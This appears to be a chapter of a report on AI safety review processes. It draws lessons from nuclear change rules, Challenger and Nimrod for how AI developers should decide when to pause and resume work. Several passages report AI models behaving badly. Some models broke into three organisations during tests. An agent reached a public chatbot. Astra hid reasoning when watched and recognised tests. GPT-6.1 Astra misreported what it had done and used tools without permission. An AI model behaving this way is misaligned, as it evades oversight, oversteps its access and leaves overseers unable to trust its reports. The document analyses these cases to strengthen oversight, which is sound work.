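American nuclear plants make changes too often for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve each one. Its rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out which ones a plant may make without prior approval.

Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, divides the work into two stages. Engineers first *screen* a change by asking whether it could adversely affect anything the plant's safety analysis relies on. If it could, they write an *evaluation* that answers eight questions. Four concern whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of accidents and equipment malfunctions that the analysis already covers. Two concern new types of accident and malfunctions with new results, and one concerns the design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last is whether the change departs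 from the method of calculation used in the analysis.

If any answer is yes, or if the change affects the technical specifications in the plant's licence, the plant must apply for a licence amendment. Otherwise it can make the change, but must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary within two years.

The question about methods is easy to overlook. Without it, engineers could make a risky change look acceptable by choosing a more lenient method of calculation. An AI developer could do the same by replacing its test attacks with easier ones. At the invented company, any change to the tests should go to Okoro, especially if it improves the score.

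The guidance also defines "minimal" numerically. An increase in the radiation dose from an accident is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. Under the same rule, if the invented company's estimate is 1% and its limit is 2%, Adeyemi could approve a change that raised the estimate to 1.1%. But if he measured each change from the latest estimate, ten such changes in a row would raise it to about 1.65% (2 − 0.9^10) without Okoro seeing any of them. The company should therefore also measure the total change since the last full approval.

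Screening can also go wrong on a large change. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. Each new generator had several hundred more tubes and other design differences, but the utility judged under 50.59 that the replacement itself didn't need the NRC's approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of others. The plant never restarted. NRC officials later disagreed about whether the utility should have applied for an amendment. A full NRC review might also have missed the flaw.

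No regulator licenses AI models in this way. The EU's AI Office receives updated Model Reports but doesn't approve a model before release. A developer that adopted the 50.59 questions would have to send the serious changes to a board committee or an outside assessor for approval, and it could stop asking for that approval.

### The ten-yearly review

The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that nuclear plants carry out a *periodic safety review* about every ten years. Many European countries require one, while the United States relies on continuous oversight and licence renewal instead. The agency's guidance lists 14 factors to examine, including ageing equipment, the safety analysis, experience at other plants, procedures and the organisation. The reviewers then assess all the findings together, because several minor weaknesses may add up to a serious one.

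A triggered review checks whether the reasons for the original approval still hold. A periodic review also applies current standards, so a plant that still meets every condition of its 1985 approval may need improvements because engineers now understand earthquakes better.

The invented company could need such a review even if none of its indicators had reached a trigger level. Suppose small declines in several safeguards have raised the share of attacks that succeed from 1% to 1.8%, just under the 2% that would trigger a review. If the company also has ten times as many customers as in May, and attacks have grown in proportion, about 18 times as many attacks now succeed. Nobody would have noticed this increase, because none of the indicators measures the number of customers.

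Ten years between reviews is far too long for AI. Anthropic's Risk Reports come every six months, which is closer to a suitable interval, and they cover the company's models and safeguards together. But they aren't required to revisit the reasons for each earlier approval, which is where a periodic review would need to start.

### Too many triggers or too few

A hypothetical company makes 1,000 changes a year to its models, safeguards and teams, and ten of them undermine an approval. Broad triggers might flag 310 changes, including all ten, while narrow triggers might flag 20, including six of the ten. If each review took two working days, the broad triggers would require 620 days of work a year. Nothing would be wrong in 97% of those reviews, and after a few months most reviewers would sign without looking.

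Screening makes broad triggers practical. Screening 310 changes at 15 minutes each takes about 78 hours. If the screener sends 30 of them to full review, those reviews take another 60 days. Even a screener who missed two of the ten important changes would do better than the narrow triggers.

If 50 reviews in a row leave the approval unchanged, either the triggers are too sensitive or the reviewers have stopped looking. Okoro could find out which by planting a false test result that should change the outcome. To find out whether it has too few triggers, the company can count the lapses that people discovered by accident. Anthropic found the intrusions by its models in July only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure, so that lapse would be included in the count.

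A trigger also needs a consequence agreed on beforehand. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. People who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Dario Amodei's checkpoint proposal from September, summarised in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, is similar. A developer whose model reached a capability threshold would need evidence of particular safety properties before training it further or deploying it.

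Both ideas depend on somebody judging the evidence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and points out that Anthropic already writes one framework for California's law and another for itself. The worry is sound, because a rule that requires a developer to write a review can't ensure that the review is thorough. Still, having two frameworks isn't proof of bad faith, since a company might reasonably keep its legal duties apart from its voluntary ones.

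### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI attributed its August pauses to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. It had already stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each research job separately to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

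OpenAI therefore used several interim states at once, and moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. The new monitoring was partly a compensating measure. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

For ordinary research jobs, the condition for resuming was fairly clear, because engineers can check whether a job runs in an isolated environment. The largest run had to wait for smaller training runs, tests of the safeguards and "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI didn't announce how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

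That vagueness matters because the evidence was hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) says the run was paused for a few weeks, and claims that before OpenAI released Astra, testers told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. According to the same commentary, Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers' uncertainty doesn't mean Astra was unsafe, and OpenAI may have relied on other safeguards. But a developer that restarts a run or releases a model on that basis should record that the alignment evidence was inconclusive and name the safeguards that made up for it.

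In September, after an agent reached a public chatbot, OpenAI paused all training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It published its guidelines for safety cases three days before training restarted.

This review seems to have changed the terms of the approval as well as repairing the fault. By November, OpenAI considered training frontier models without live internet access to be the responsible approach. It now tests the isolation continuously by having its strongest models try to break out of the training systems or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is much better than a single inspection before restarting, because the test gets harder as the models improve.

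### The release that OpenAI cancelled

At the end of September, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though no outside incident had forced it to. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal (as quoted by thezvi) that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas: it was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and it would press on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

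The comparison with the previous model made a good trigger because OpenAI only had to notice that the new model was worse than one it already sold, not decide how much deception is acceptable in general. But comparing each model only with the last one could miss a slow decline, as happened with the invented company's classifier.

OpenAI did not announce any conditions for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. It hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions, so any future approval will require evidence that the new training removed these faults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. If so, that's encouraging, because a review process that never stops a release is probably not thorough.

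### Anthropic's halted evaluations and delayed training

After its models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks to improve their monitoring and isolation. It's not clear what Anthropic required before restarting the evaluations.

Anthropic disclosed these pauses in a post on 31 August. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic could reply that its incidents were operational failures, as it had argued in July. Still, an outsider reading about the two companies in mid-August would have misjudged how much their responses differed.

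On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect its models against theft, improve its training data and environments, and check whether major algorithmic advances would make models harder to monitor. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

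Periodic reviews should happen even without an incident, so the missing trigger isn't a fault. The condition for resuming is harder to defend. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei's aim to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", but outsiders can't see that standard, so they can't use it to judge whether January is late enough.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this criticism forcefully, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that only Anthropic can decide when the work is finished. It also notes that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and accepts that the delay was real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic didn't announce that it had met its threshold for automated research until 10 November,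 about two weeks after the prospectus, so that announcement can't have caused the delay, though the company may have expected to meet the threshold.

Anthropic's new 14-day wait is an interim state that begins automatically, and a model can't help with research on more capable successors until it ends. Safety and security research are exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work is exempt and that nobody is known to check the log. An outside evaluator could make those decisions and check the log fairly easily, and would need only a list of the jobs that used the model to start.

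| Decision | Trigger | Interim state | Condition for resuming | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face incident; Astra's possible cyber capabilities | Some training paused; other jobs restricted | Secure environment for each job; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Post of 18 August; later a technical report |
| OpenAI, September | Agent reached a public chatbot | Tool-using work on the most capable models paused | Confidence in additional safeguards | Incident report; safety-case guidelines |
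| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse test results than its predecessor | Release cancelled | None announced | Statements to the press; brief mention in November |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Intrusions into three organisations | External evaluations halted; some training paused | Monitoring and isolation for training; unclear for evaluations | Account of the incidents; post of 31 August |
| Anthropic's next model | None, according to Anthropic | Initial training delayed by at least six weeks | An unpublished higher standard | Prospectus; essay of 30 November |

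No outsider is known to have had the power to refuse a restart in any of these cases. Both companies deserve credit for stopping work at considerable cost, but the people who wanted to proceed could also have been the ones who closed the review.

### When everyone assumes the system is safe

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. The Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who produced the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. The contractor, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

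The usual remedy is independent challenge, which requires challengers with access, time and a reason to look for trouble. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but it provided no real challenge. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ hadn't read BAE's reports and sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting at which the customer accepted the work.

OpenAI's recent agreements with four outside assessors provide some of this. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, says it will have six people inside the company for four months to test claims such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless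 OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused. thezvi considers this useful but less than the employee-level access that Altman promised.

Outside readers do find weaknesses. METR, for example, judged the evidence in part of Anthropic's first Risk Report inadequate, even though it agreed with the conclusion. This is evidence that independent challenge improves a company's safety argument. It is much harder to establish whether it prevents accidents, because serious accidents are rare and companies usually change several things at once.

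Employees can also challenge decisions under review, if they feel able to. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from speaking openly about risks, Financial Express reported. Even if OpenAI is right that it didn't dismiss them for speaking openly about risks, a colleague who doesn't know the details may keep quiet at the next review.

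### When each exception becomes the new normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found heat damage to the rubber seals in these joints as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that they worked within the rules. They analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and continued with further flights. When they found damage again, they compared it with what they had already accepted. She calls this the "normalization of deviance".

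The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned about the cold, but they had trouble proving that it made heat damage to the joints worse. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later looked at the undamaged flights as well. Heat damage had occurred on all four launches with the joint at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. Anyone who looked only at the flights with damage would have missed most of that pattern.

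Expiry by default is meant to stop exceptions from accumulating, since each one ends unless somebody justifies it again. In 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of problems with the shuttle's booster seals. Each flight then needed a waiver, and an official granted one for six flights in a row. Expiry dates won't stop exceptions from accumulating if people can renew them with a signature and no new evidence.

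Letting approvals expire can work for simple decisions. Hospitals sometimes leave urinary catheters in too long, which causes infections. Meddings and colleagues (2010) combined studies of systems that reminded staff to reconsider a catheter or ordered its removal by default. Infections fell by 52%, and patients had a catheter for 37% less time. Removing a catheter is much easier than stopping a product that brings in revenue, so an AI developer should expect a smaller effect. It can make expiry work better by requiring each renewal to compare the current state with the original approval, and by sending a second renewal to someone more senior.

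### When reviewers look only for reassurance

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will notice evidence for that conclusion and explain away the rest. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

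A safety case can include that search if the people writing it list everything that would defeat each claim and then look for it, as Marsh did by running the monitor against attacks that had already beaten the classifier. Leveson's criticism applies most strongly to a review that starts from the old safety case, because the reviewer already has a persuasive argument for the answer everyone wants.

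Psychologists have some evidence that the search helps. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave studies of the death penalty to students with strong views on it. The students became less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result, while asking them to be fair and unbiased did little. Okoro could similarly ask whether Lind would have accepted the test if the retrained classifier had stopped 340 attacks instead of 384.

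It also matters who makes the case against closing a review. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, found that groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a more balanced way than groups with an appointed devil's advocate. Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone from another team writes the dissent. This is better than having no dissent, but the writer may raise objections they don't believe. At the invented company, Marsh has doubted since May that the two safeguards fail independently. Okoro should ask Marsh to write the case against closing the review, and should answer it before she signs.
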